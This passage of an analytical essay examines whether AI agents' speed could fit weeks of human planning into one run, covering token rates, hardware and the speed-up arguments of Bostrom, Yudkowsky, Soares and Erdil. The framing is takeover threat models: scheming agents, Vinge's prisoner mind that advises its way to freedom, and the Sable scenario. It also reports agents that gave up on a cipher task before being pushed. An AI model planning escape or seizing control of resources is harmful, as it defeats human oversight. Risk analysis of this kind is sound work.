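# Can an AI agent's speed of thought compress weeks of human planning into one short run?

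## The speed argument and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. Someone gives it a goal, and it works out steps, runs programs, reads web pages and sends messages until it finishes or somebody stops it. Agents can produce reasoning much faster than people can, and some writers on catastrophic AI risk conclude that an agent could do weeks of human planning in a few hours. At 50 times human speed, for example, three 40-hour weeks of work would take 2.4 hours.

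Fifty is only a round figure, and the gain in calendar time is larger. Three weeks contain 504 hours, of which the person works 120. An agent takes no breaks, so even at human speed it would finish 120 hours of work in five days. At fifty times human speed it would finish in 2.4 hours, which shortens the three weeks by a factor of 210. That is 50 from faster thinking multiplied by 4.2 from working without breaks.

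Everyone accepts the division, but people disagree about which hours it applies to. If part of those three weeks was spent waiting for a landlord to answer a letter, a tenant who thinks faster won't get the answer sooner.

Risk writers care about the result because an agent's aims can change between one run (one continuous period of work by one agent) and the next. A plan that takes many runs requires the agent to have the same aims in each, possibly with no memory of the earlier ones. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets a related condition for the scheming it analyses, that the model care about what happens after its training episode ends. If the whole plan fits in one run, the agent's aims need to last only for that run, perhaps an afternoon.

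### Bostrom's fast mind

The usual source for the argument is *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that greatly outperform people. Bostrom distinguishes three ways they could do so: being faster, combining many smaller minds, and thinking better. He defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do everything a human intellect can, but "much faster", by which he means something like several powers of ten. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware.

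Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the passage that readers tend to remember. At 10,000 times human speed, Bostrom writes, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Suppose a friend of this mind drops a teacup. The mind watches the cup sink towards the carpet over several hours, "like a comet silently gliding through space", and has time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. (Bostrom is a little generous. A fall of one metre lasts about 0.45 seconds, which at 10,000 times comes to 75 minutes, so the nap would have to be brief.)

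The example also shows the difficulty, because thinking faster does not slow the cup's fall or speed up delivery of the new one. Bostrom saw this and concluded that a fast mind would prefer to work with digital objects. It could live in virtual reality and earn its keep in the information economy. Otherwise, it might handle matter through tiny manipulators, since small limbs can move faster than large ones. It would mostly talk to other fast minds, because people would seem unbearably slow. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarizes this as coping "by being very tiny, or virtual". Much of the later disagreement is about how far a fast mind could avoid physical delays in these two ways.

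Bostrom expected such speeds because computer hardware runs much faster than neurons. In a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 signals a second and that of a microprocessor at about two billion operations a second, a ratio of ten million. He adds that anything the brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred sequential operations, and that the brain compensates by doing a great many things at once.

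That ratio of ten million is easy to misuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, discuss a similar comparison in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use it to show how quickly physics could in principle allow the abstract work of human-style thinking to happen, not to forecast how many transistor operations it takes to simulate a neuron. A language model uses an enormous number of chip operations on every word, so we can infer very little from the ratio about how fast an agent thinks in 2026.

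Unlike the emulation in Bostrom's example, current agents also vary in speed by task. An emulation is a human mind with everything sped up by the same factor, so a single number describes its speed. A language model may read a long document in seconds and then struggle for minutes with a website that a child could use, so any figure for its speed applies only to a particular kind of work.

### The terms

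"Fast" can mean that one agent thinks quickly, that a thousand agents work at once, or that a job which would take a person all day is finished by noon. The argument needs a separate term for each.

A *run* lasts from the agent's starting instruction until the agent stops or someone stops it, whether or not the task is finished. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers on long tasks for agents, defines two related terms. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, and a *session* is a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent. One episode can stretch over several sessions if the system saves its state in between, but a run cannot, because it is continuous.

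An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own working memory. Two people who open the same chatbot at the same moment talk to two instances, and neither instance has access to the other's conversation. Models read and write in *tokens*, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word email is roughly 400 tokens. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens a model can hold at once. When it is full, some of the text has to be stored elsewhere or discarded.

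A run can continue beyond what fits in the model's context window. Chen and colleagues call the software around the model a *harness*, and it can carry a long task through a short window by summarising earlier steps and discarding the originals, at some risk of losing something important. They stress that the length of a task, the size of the window and the persistence of memory are independent of one another. A plan that would take people three weeks therefore does not need a window large enough to hold three weeks of notes.

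*Serial speed* is how fast one agent takes thinking steps that each depend on the one before. In long division, for example, you can't work out the third digit of the answer before the second. The *speed-up factor*, *s*, is the agent's serial speed divided by a person's on the same work. If a lawyer reads a contract in twenty minutes and an agent reads it in ten seconds, *s* is 120 for reading contracts. Work that takes a person *T* hours then takes the agent *T*/*s* hours, as long as thinking speed is what limits the work.

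*Parallel copies* are many instances working at the same time. They add total work but do not shorten a chain of dependent steps, so a thousand instances working for an hour supply a thousand hours of agent work but not a thousand-hour train of thought. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates this with a search for a single fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner. Copies can be mistaken for speed because they are so easy to make. In the excerpt that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom notes that one can copy software until it fills the available hardware, while people reproduce slowly and every child starts from nothing.

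*Wall-clock time* is time as an ordinary clock measures it, and *human-equivalent time* is how long a skilled person would need for the same work. If a dishwasher takes two hours to clean plates that someone could wash by hand in twenty minutes, its wall-clock time is two hours and the human-equivalent time is twenty minutes. The distinction matters for agents because researchers usually express the size of a task in human time. Chen and colleagues use *autonomy time* to mean the length of task, in human time, that an agent completes at some fixed success rate, such as 50%. Readers therefore can't tell from "this agent can do twenty-hour tasks" how long the agent takes.

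An agent also doesn't have to keep track of the wall clock. Carlsmith separates "calendar time" from "model time", which might be measured in tokens or computing steps. If a user waits until the next morning to reply to the agent, a night of calendar time has passed but almost no model time.

A *tool call* is an action the agent takes outside the model, such as running a program or loading a web page. An *external clock* is a process whose duration does not depend on how fast the agent thinks, such as bread dough rising or a stranger making up her mind. Most tool calls are small examples, because once the agent has made the call, the wait depends on the program or the server. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that a farmer who was ten times faster would still not get ten summers a year.

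Finally, the *critical path* is the longest chain of dependent steps in a plan, and it sets the shortest time the plan can take. In a roast dinner, the chicken might need 15 minutes of preparation, 90 in the oven and 10 to rest, for a total of 115. The potatoes need 20 minutes of peeling and 50 of roasting. A cook who peels potatoes ten times faster serves dinner at the same time, because the potatoes are not on the critical path. Preparing the chicken ten times faster saves 13.5 minutes, and nearly all the remaining time is roasting and resting, which a faster cook can't shorten.

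### The argument and where its critics push

With those words in place, the speed argument runs as follows.

1. AI agents think many times faster than people.
2. Most of a large plan is thinking and digital work.
3. An agent can shorten, overlap or avoid the remainder.
4. So the whole plan fits in a short run.

Premises 1 and 2 do not yield the conclusion without premise 3, because "most" allows some of the work to continue at its old pace. If a tenth of the 120 hours does so, that tenth alone takes 12 hours, five times the 2.4 hours in the opening sum. Engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law.

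Critics of premise 1 grant that agents produce text quickly but doubt that they produce finished work at the same rate. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift from the goal, and they note that single-step tests reveal none of these failures. If an agent has to do a job three times to get it right, a 50-fold speedup falls to about 17-fold, which is still fast. Objections of this kind mostly lower the estimated speedup. To refute the premise, a critic would have to show that repetition and tool calls use up nearly the whole advantage.

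Premise 2 is a claim about what plans consist of. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 5* tested something close to it by imagining that physics became ten times slower, instead of people becoming ten times faster. Crops would take ten times as long to grow, and smelting and heavy manufacturing would slow down badly, but office work would hardly change and email would work as before. So whether a plan compresses depends on which kind of work it involves, and many ambitious human projects involve both.

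The defender's best reply is that the agent can choose its plan. A typical human project mixes desk work with waiting, but an agent comparing a hundred plans can pick the one that is nearly all digital, which is roughly what Bostrom expected his fast mind to prefer. A critic then has to show that every plan good enough for the purpose includes a lot of slow work, which is harder than showing that most do. However, the plans that worry risk writers involve getting control of money, machines or people, and such plans seem less likely to have an all-digital version than, say, a plan to write software.

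Premise 3 combines three quite different ways to reduce waiting. Paying for express delivery shortens a wait. Posting all the letters on Monday, instead of sending each one after the last reply, overlaps waits. Buying something ready-made that would take a month to make avoids a wait. Overlapping is the least controversial, since any competent project manager does it, but it cannot make a project shorter than its critical path. The objection that the technology writer Kevin Kelly labels "thinkism" applies mainly to avoiding waits, because he denies that more intelligence can replace experiments and experience that take time. One reader in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion made a similar point about medicine, saying that a superintelligent drug developer would, at least initially, still have to give people the drug and wait years to see its effects.

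A reader can also accept all three premises and still object to the word "run" in the conclusion. Chen and colleagues define a task's *horizon* as the number of decisions, actions or exchanges with the environment needed to complete it, and this number does not shrink when the agent speeds up. A plan with 5,000 dependent decisions has 5,000 whether it takes three weeks or one afternoon. If a fast agent and a slow one both make one serious mistake per thousand decisions, each makes five over the whole plan, but with the fast agent everyone, including the agent, has less wall-clock time to notice them.

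## How fast an AI agent thinks compared with a person

Premise 1 of the speed argument depends on how much faster an AI can think than a person, and well-informed people have given very different estimates. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Ege Erdil, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. They disagree partly because Yudkowsky and Soares ask how fast physics would let a brain-like machine run, while Erdil asks how fast real chips run real models.

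### Transistors and neurons

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the speeds of transistors and neurons on the If Anyone Builds It website. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. A neuron sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, each time it fires. If a computer needs a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one spike, then at a billion operations a second it does the work of a million spikes a second. That is 10,000 times faster than the neuron.

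Only operations done in sequence count here. Recording one neuron's state might take hundreds of transistors, but they can all switch at once, so using more of them makes the chip bigger without making it slower. To fill the thousand steps, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a pulse whose strength changes 999 times, each change depending on the one before, which they consider a very generous allowance. It covers only the passing of the spike, not how a neuron "decides" whether to fire. They say scientists have no agreed figure for how many steps that decision takes, but they would be surprised if it took well over a thousand in sequence.

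The result applies to a machine that nobody has built, whose circuits would run a good enough copy of whatever the brain does. It gives a fair reason to doubt that human speed is a natural limit.

Erdil recalls that Yudkowsky used the comparison in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Erdil published his objection to it on the forum LessWrong in January 2024, more than a year before the book came out. He argues that nothing useful happens in one tick of a chip's clock. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about a billion times a second. On Nvidia's A100, reading from the nearest memory cache takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. Such delays add up, so the chip needs at least about 4.5 microseconds to do any matrix multiplication (the basic operation of a language model) and about 100 microseconds to do one big enough to use the chip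 efficiently.

A typical model has around 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications, and each multiplication needs the result of the one before. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model can produce 50 tokens a second for one user. The chip can process many other users' requests in the same 20 milliseconds, so its total output can be far more than the 50 tokens a second each user gets.

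The 20 milliseconds partly reflects cost, because Erdil assumes an operator who wants to keep the chip busy. An operator willing to spread the model thinly over many chips and leave most of their capacity idle could do the same 200 multiplications in 4.5 microseconds each, or 0.9 milliseconds in total, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second. Some companies reached speeds of about that order in 2026, though not all of them used GPUs.

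One commenter replied that Erdil's objection applies to neurons too, since no useful thought takes place in a single spike either. Another reply compared power density instead of clock speed. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01, a ratio of 100,000. Since a circuit that can take more power can usually run faster, whoever learns to run the brain's computations in silicon should be able to run them several orders of magnitude faster than the brain does. That seems right, but it depends on someone learning how to do this, and today's language models are not copies of the brain.

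Other commenters based their estimates on output rather than hardware. One expected that AI would eventually do a company founder's individual tasks, such as looking up a point of tax law or drafting a job advertisement, 10 to 100 times faster than a person, not counting time spent waiting for other people. Erdil accepted that AIs can think faster than people but denied that the models of the time did so once he adjusted for the quality of their thinking. He also rejected a speed-up of ten million times, the ratio of a GPU's clock speed to a neuron's firing rate. By the end of the thread, the serious estimates ranged from no speed-up to a hundredfold one.

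### From tokens to human speed

For an agent built on a language model, the easiest thing to measure is how many tokens it produces each second. A token averages three quarters of a word and a minute has sixty seconds, so:

*s* = (tokens per second × 0.75 × 60) ÷ (human words per minute)

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens a second. That is up to 14 times the model's standard speed, which must therefore be about 53 tokens a second. Yudkowsky and Soares put human thought at 200 words a minute. At standard speed, the model writes 2,385 words a minute, so *s* is about 12. At 750 tokens a second, it writes 33,750 words a minute, so *s* is about 170. The 120 hours of work in the three-week plan would take 10 hours at standard speed and a little over 40 minutes at Ultrafast's top speed.

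By the same formula, the transistor argument's speed-up of 10,000 would require about 44,000 tokens a second, nearly sixty times what Ultrafast delivers.

The speed of human thought is much less certain than the speed of a model. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who in 2023 forecast the speed of future models, collected several possible measures. Skilled readers read about 300 words a minute, and people speak at about 160. In silent thought, people seem to use flashes of words rather than whole sentences, at about 380 words a minute, or about 4,200 if the flashes are expanded into full sentences. Erdil instead used fast typing as the comparison, at perhaps one word a second.

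| What the person is doing | Words a minute | Speed-up at 53 tokens a second | Speed-up at 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing quickly | 60 | 40 | 560 |
| Speaking | 160 | 15 | 210 |
| Thinking (Yudkowsky and Soares) | 200 | 12 | 170 |
| Reading | 300 | 8 | 110 |
| Thinking, in flashes of words | 380 | 6 | 90 |
| Thinking, expanded into sentences | 4,200 | 0.6 | 8 |

The standard model is either 40 times faster than a person or somewhat slower, depending on the row, and the right row depends on the work. An agent drafting a letter should be compared with someone typing, and an agent deciding what to do next with someone thinking, but nobody knows how many written words a silent thought equals. The bottom row deserves more attention than it usually gets because models tend to reason in full, rather wordy sentences. If we count the model's words that way, we should count the person's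 the same way.

The table may also understate the gap, because it uses rates that people reach only in bursts. Nobody types a word a second for eight hours. One of Erdil's commenters calculated that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily 100 times what an average developer writes. The typing row implies a ratio of only about 37. The commenter also conceded that models in early 2024 wrote mostly boilerplate, so the comparison held for the number of lines but not for their value.

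### Why a token is not a fixed amount of thought

Even if everyone agreed on the human rate, two models that produce 50 tokens a second may not be thinking equally fast, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Finout's *Claude Opus 4.8 Pricing 2026* (2026) reports that when Anthropic changed its method between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, customers' effective costs rose by up to 35%, because the same text now took more tokens. At the same number of tokens a second, Opus 4.7 would write up to a quarter fewer words. Steinhardt used three quarters of a word per token but suspected that two thirds or even a half was more realistic. At half a word per token, Ultrafast's speed-up falls from 170 to about 110.

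Tokens also differ in how much they contribute to an answer. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, a 2025 essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes models' written reasoning as highly wasteful and suggests shortening it by cutting useless branches and wording the rest more tersely. A model that did this would finish sooner even if it produced tokens at the same rate.

The quality of each token matters more than either of these, since anyone can generate random tokens very quickly. Erdil noted that GPT-4 took longer per token than the older and smaller GPT-3.5, yet most people would say that GPT-4 thought faster on a hard problem because it solved it. He added that anyone who measures thought in tokens should also accept that a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. One commenter sensibly suggested comparing speeds only on tasks that both the person and the machine can do, and giving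 most weight to the hard ones.

In two comparisons, Ultrafast sped up whole tasks by less than it sped up token output. Cerebras, the company whose chips run Ultrafast, compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that Ultrafast produced tokens 11 times faster than Fable 5 but finished the exam 7 times faster, in 11 hours and 11 minutes against 78 hours and 27 minutes. The two models may have written different amounts for each question, or spent different amounts of time on things other than writing. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast made it 5.6 times faster on the office tasks of a test called GDPval, although it produced tokens 14 times faster.

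### Speeds in 2026

The table below gives the speed of a single stream of output, which matters for serial speed, and converts it at 200 words a minute. The speeds for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 follow from Er's statement that Ultrafast is 11 times faster than Fable 5 and 5 times faster than Opus 4.8's fast mode.

| Model and service | Tokens a second | Speed-up over a person |
|---|---|---|
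| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | about 40 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 53 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 68 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 150 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 170 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on one Nvidia rack | 848 | 190 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro, UltraSpeed | 1,000 to 1,200 | 225 to 270 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, on Cerebras chips (2024) | 2,000 | 450 |

So an ordinary customer of a leading company gets roughly 10 to 15 times human speed on this baseline, and somewhat more by paying extra. Speed-ups of 170 times or more exist but are hard to buy. OpenAI released Ultrafast as a limited preview for selected customers. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, offered its fast service only to approved applicants and only for two weeks, according to its *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026). The DeepSeek figure comes from a test in which a single agent used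 a rack of Nvidia's chips, according to EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026). About a month earlier, the same rack had produced 596 tokens a second for one agent, so the speed rose by 42%.

Small models have been faster than this for some time. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, saw Cerebras run the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 2,000 tokens a second in October 2024. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) In February 2026, OpenAI said its new coding model ran at 1,000 tokens a second. Willison gave that model and OpenAI's regular coding model his usual test, which is to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The regular model was much slower but drew a much better pelican.

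In 2026, such speeds reached large models. Xiaomi's model has a trillion parameters, about fourteen times as many as that Llama model, and GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's most capable public model when Ultrafast appeared. Cerebras (2026) has since introduced the CS-4, which it calls the fastest AI accelerator in the industry.

Models can also run slower than advertised. *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*, published by the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis in spring 2026, found that the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 had recently slowed from more than 100 tokens a second to about 70. Standard mode ran at 40, so fast mode was no longer 2.5 times faster, as advertised. An agent whose plan depends on a particular speed could therefore run slower than planned when its supplier is busy.

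### What speed costs

To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's weights out of memory. Steinhardt uses the example of GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters take up 175 gigabytes at one byte each. An A100 chip can read about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so even if all the weights fitted in its memory, it could read them only about 12 times a second. Larger models are slower mainly because they have more weights to read. Many recent models read less by using only a fraction of their weights for each token. DeepSeek V3.1, for instance, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion for each token.

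Operators make this affordable by serving many customers at once. After reading a block of weights, the chip can apply it to hundreds of people's texts before moving on to the next block. This produces the most tokens per chip, but each customer has to wait for the rest of the batch. To serve one customer faster, a company can put fewer people in the batch or spread the model over more chips. Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* describes Anthropic's fast mode as the identical model with more computing power behind each request.

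Cerebras gets its speed by keeping a model's weights in very fast memory next to the processors, so they never have to come from outside the chip. Each chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer but holds only 44 gigabytes, so a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would need 23 of them.

Faster output therefore costs more, though the premium has changed. Anthropic's documentation, *Fast mode*, lists output from the fast versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 at $150 per million tokens, six times the standard $25, for a nominal 2.5-fold speed-up. For Opus 4.8, the fast price fell to $50. Xiaomi charged three times its normal price for roughly ten times the speed. SemiAnalysis reports that 80% of its AI spending in April, when that spending peaked at a rate of $10 million a year, went on Opus 4.6's fast mode. When the more capable Opus 4.7 came out without a fast mode, many of the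 firm's engineers refused to switch.

### A forecast from 2023

Steinhardt's forecast is one way to judge whether this progress is surprising. In April 2023 he measured GPT-4 at about 370 words a minute, almost exactly his baseline of 380 for human thought, and GPT-3.5 at about three times as fast. His median forecast for a typical language model in 2030 was five times human speed, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 0.5 and 20 times. He chose five because he expected the practical benefits of more speed to diminish beyond that point.

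He added that a company could run a model much faster by giving up some total output. By his rule, it can replace *k*³ copies of a model with one copy that runs *k*² times faster. With *k* = 5, the hardware for 125 copies runs one copy 25 times faster, and total output falls to a fifth. A model that starts at five times human speed then reaches 125 times human speed, and each token costs about five times as much to produce.

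By 2026, AI models had reached the speeds Steinhardt forecast for 2030. Standard GPT-5.6 Sol runs at 6 times human speed on his baseline, slightly above his median. Ultrafast reaches about 90 times and Xiaomi's service about 120 to 140, which meets or nearly meets his forecast for the high-speed version. His rule about cost also holds up rather well. It predicts that running ten times faster cuts total output by a factor of √10, or 3.2, and Xiaomi charged three times as much, though that was a promotional price and the match may be partly luck. For Anthropic's 2.5-fold speed-up, the rule predicts a cost 1.6 times as high, but customers paid six times as much for Opus 4.6 and twice as much for Opus 4.8. Prices depend on what customers will pay as well as on what chips cost, so an exact fit is unlikely.

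He thought customers would see little point in going beyond five times human speed, but that view looks weaker now, given what companies have built and what SemiAnalysis paid. He also thought people should picture a fast model as a "sped-up worker" with skills unlike a person's, rather than a sped-up human.

How much faster models could still become depends on engineering and money. In the discussion under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models proposed giving every weight its own multiplying circuit. A model the size of GPT-3.5 would need about 310,000 times more silicon than one of Nvidia's H100 chips, and it might run a million times faster than the brain. Erdil replied that such a chip for a brain-sized network would cover about two square kilometres. Light can cross a kilometre only 300,000 times a second, which limits the speed-up to 300 over a brain that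 the engineer had put at a thousand steps a second. The engineer answered that the design would use thousands of small chips passing work along in stages, but admitted that no business would build it, because slower shared hardware is more profitable.

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes cheaper ways to speed up a model, including shorter reasoning, more compact programming languages and chips with one model's weights wired in permanently. It suggests that all of these together might cut the time for a programming task that took a small model 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. This estimate is informed speculation about a small model, and nobody has shown that a frontier model could achieve a similar speedup.

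### Thirty days or fourteen thousand years

The figures so far describe one stream of thought. Adding streams together gives much larger numbers, and the best-known example comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's story, a fictional company named Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which reasons mostly in vectors (lists of 16,384 numbers) instead of words. AI in Context, a group that retold the story in a video, reproduces the calculation in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable thinks a hundred vectors a second on each of 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours, which makes over a trillion vectors. If each were worth one English word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to think that many words.

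The book's calculation is correct, though it rounds the total down to a trillion vectors. The exact figure is 1.15 trillion, or about 16,400 years of human thought. But that total combines the length of each stream of Sable's thinking with the number of streams running in parallel. Each GPU produces 100 vectors a second for 57,600 seconds, or 5.76 million in all. A person thinks 192,000 words in a sixteen-hour day, so if one vector counts as one word, one GPU's stream equals 30 days of human thought. The remaining factor of 200,000 comes from running 200,000 such streams at once.

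Each Sable stream runs at 30 times human speed, well below Ultrafast's 170 times. A single Ultrafast stream running for sixteen hours would produce about 169 human days of text. Sable's vectors might each hold much more than a word, as the book says, in which case its streams would carry correspondingly more thought.

The book gives Sable a "parallel scaling law", meaning that it performs better the more machines it runs on at once. This is meant to let many parallel streams of thought achieve something like what one long stream would. The streams are supposed to resemble "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn" more than 200,000 people talking to each other. This assumes that one stream's discoveries reach the others almost at once, and that the others can use them without first reading and absorbing them, as separate instances would have to.

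If all that were true, it would help a great deal with some kinds of work and very little with others. Imagine a proof in a thousand steps, where each step depends on the last, and suppose that the mathematician must try up to a hundred ideas at each step to find one that works. A single stream may need 100,000 attempts. A hundred streams that share everything can try all the ideas for a step at once, and finish in a thousand rounds. With 200,000 streams it still takes a thousand rounds, because the next step cannot begin until somebody has finished this one, and 199,900 of the streams have nothing useful to do. (They could guess at later steps in advance, which would help if the guesses were good.)

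AI in Context left parallel scaling out of its version, partly because today's most powerful models do not have it, though the group thinks they plausibly could within a few years. In that version, Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in ordinary tokens. Existing systems do use parallelism in simpler ways. Xiaomi suggests using its extra speed to run dozens of lines of reasoning at once and check them against each other, and *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests running ten copies and keeping the best answer.

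The smaller figure of thirty days, rather than fourteen thousand years, may well be enough to support the claim that an agent can fit weeks of human planning into one night. At sixteen hours a day, thirty days is 480 hours, four times the 120 hours of work in the three-week plan.

### Vinge's dog

The speed argument assumes that more thinking of the same quality is worth having, and the oldest objection to it is that this assumption is wrong. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. To show the difference, he imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence relied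 on the weak version, and that people would learn more by trying to imagine the strong one.

He still thought speed could be useful. In the same passage he described a mind locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than it does. He had little doubt that over years, by its own clock, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the masters. He also qualified the dog example, since a dog's mind that someone had cleverly rewired before speeding it up might be different.

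One reply is that speed and intelligence can partly substitute for one another. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* takes this point from control theory, where a crude robot hand can do remarkable things if its controller reacts within milliseconds. In games such as StarCraft, AI players gained a superhuman advantage by moving their units so quickly that researchers tried to slow them down. According to the essay, the trade can become unfavourable at the extremes, and a dog is presumably an extreme case.

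The speed-up factor *s* compares times on the same work, so it means nothing for a task that one side can't do at all, such as a dog completing a tax return. Current agents can do a lot of human work, so for them the doubtful cases are jobs they manage only sometimes. Suppose an agent gets a task right once in twenty attempts. It would need twenty attempts on average, but at 170 times human speed it would still finish in less than an eighth of the time taken by a person who succeeds at the first. This works only if the agent can tell which attempt succeeded. It can run tests on a computer program, but it has no obvious way to choose among twenty drafts of a negotiating strategy.

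Erdil pointed out that in 1997 a chess program on a home computer could play as well as the best humans if it got vastly more time than they did. A commenter objected that extra time had historically favoured the humans, who searched more selectively and so could follow the important lines much deeper, and cited correspondence chess, in which players may take days over a move. Both claims can be true, because the commenter gives extra time to both players and Erdil gives it only to the machine. An agent running at 170 times human speed is like Erdil's machine, since it gets about a week of uninterrupted thought for every hour its opponent has. How much that time helps depends on whether the agent can recognise a better move when it finds one.

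## What agents have already done in hours that takes people weeks

An agent could work as fast as its text speed allows only if it made no mistakes and never waited for its tools. To measure its actual speed on a finished job, we can divide the time a person would need by the agent's wall-clock time. If an agent spends two hours on a job that would take a person forty, the ratio is 20. The ratio can exceed the speed-up factor *s* because many instances can share one job, and it falls whenever the agent has to redo something.

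There are plenty of impressive cases by now, but few of them come with both times.

### Kosmos

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a system that analyses scientific data for up to 12 hours. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research question, and Kosmos works in cycles, each with up to ten data analyses or literature searches running in parallel. It collects the results in a shared record, which the paper calls a world model, and uses this to choose the tasks for the next cycle. In an average run, Kosmos performs 166 analyses and 36 literature searches, executing 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers. At the end it writes three or four reports.

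Mitchener and colleagues first estimated the human-equivalent time by counting tasks, allowing a person 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do an analysis. An average run comes to 375 hours of reading and 332 of analysis, or about four months at 174 working hours a month. The paper's own figure, averaged over six runs, is 4.1 months. They then asked collaborating academic groups how long the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them, and the seven estimates averaged 6.14 months. For a full 12-hour run, the ratio of human time to run time is 59 by the first method and 89 by the second.

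Kosmos analyzed measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice from a then-unpublished study. It concluded, as the original team had, that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which takes less energy than making new ones. Nine of the 15 chemicals it ranked highest were on the team's list. Of the seven discoveries in the paper, three reproduce results that scientists had already reached and four add something new.

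The reports also contain many errors. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of them and found 79.4% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements that came straight from data analysis and 57.9% for those that interpreted the results.

### A signature scheme, a cipher and a conjecture

HAWK is a method for signing digital documents that its designers entered in a US government competition for signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two years of expert review when an Anthropic researcher set several instances of Claude Mythos Preview to work on it, according to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Finding, developing and verifying an attack took about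 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million.

Anthropic does not estimate how long a specialist would have taken. The two years of review can't answer this, because the reviewers were also studying other candidates, and the time they spent without finding the flaw doesn't show how much work it takes to find. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and extended well-known tools. The agent was 1.3 times as fast if a specialist with the right idea could have done it in two 40-hour weeks, and 17 times as fast if it would have taken six months at 174 hours each.

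In the same project, Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The weakened version scrambles data in seven rounds instead of ten. At first the agents gave up, saying the problem was too hard. After a researcher told them they needed to try, they rewrote their own instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days the researcher sent only three substantive messages, telling them to aim higher and stick to the target. The agents found the key idea three days after the last message, and after a few more days of refinement their attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. Anthropic says the whole discovery took about a week.

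OpenAI had an AI-generated proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026. It finished a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, the next day, according to 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The formal version therefore took about a day, but the date of the proof does not show when the model started work on it. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991, and mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. They also worked on many other things during those 35 years, so the full period does not measure how much work they spent on the conjecture.

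### A simulated network

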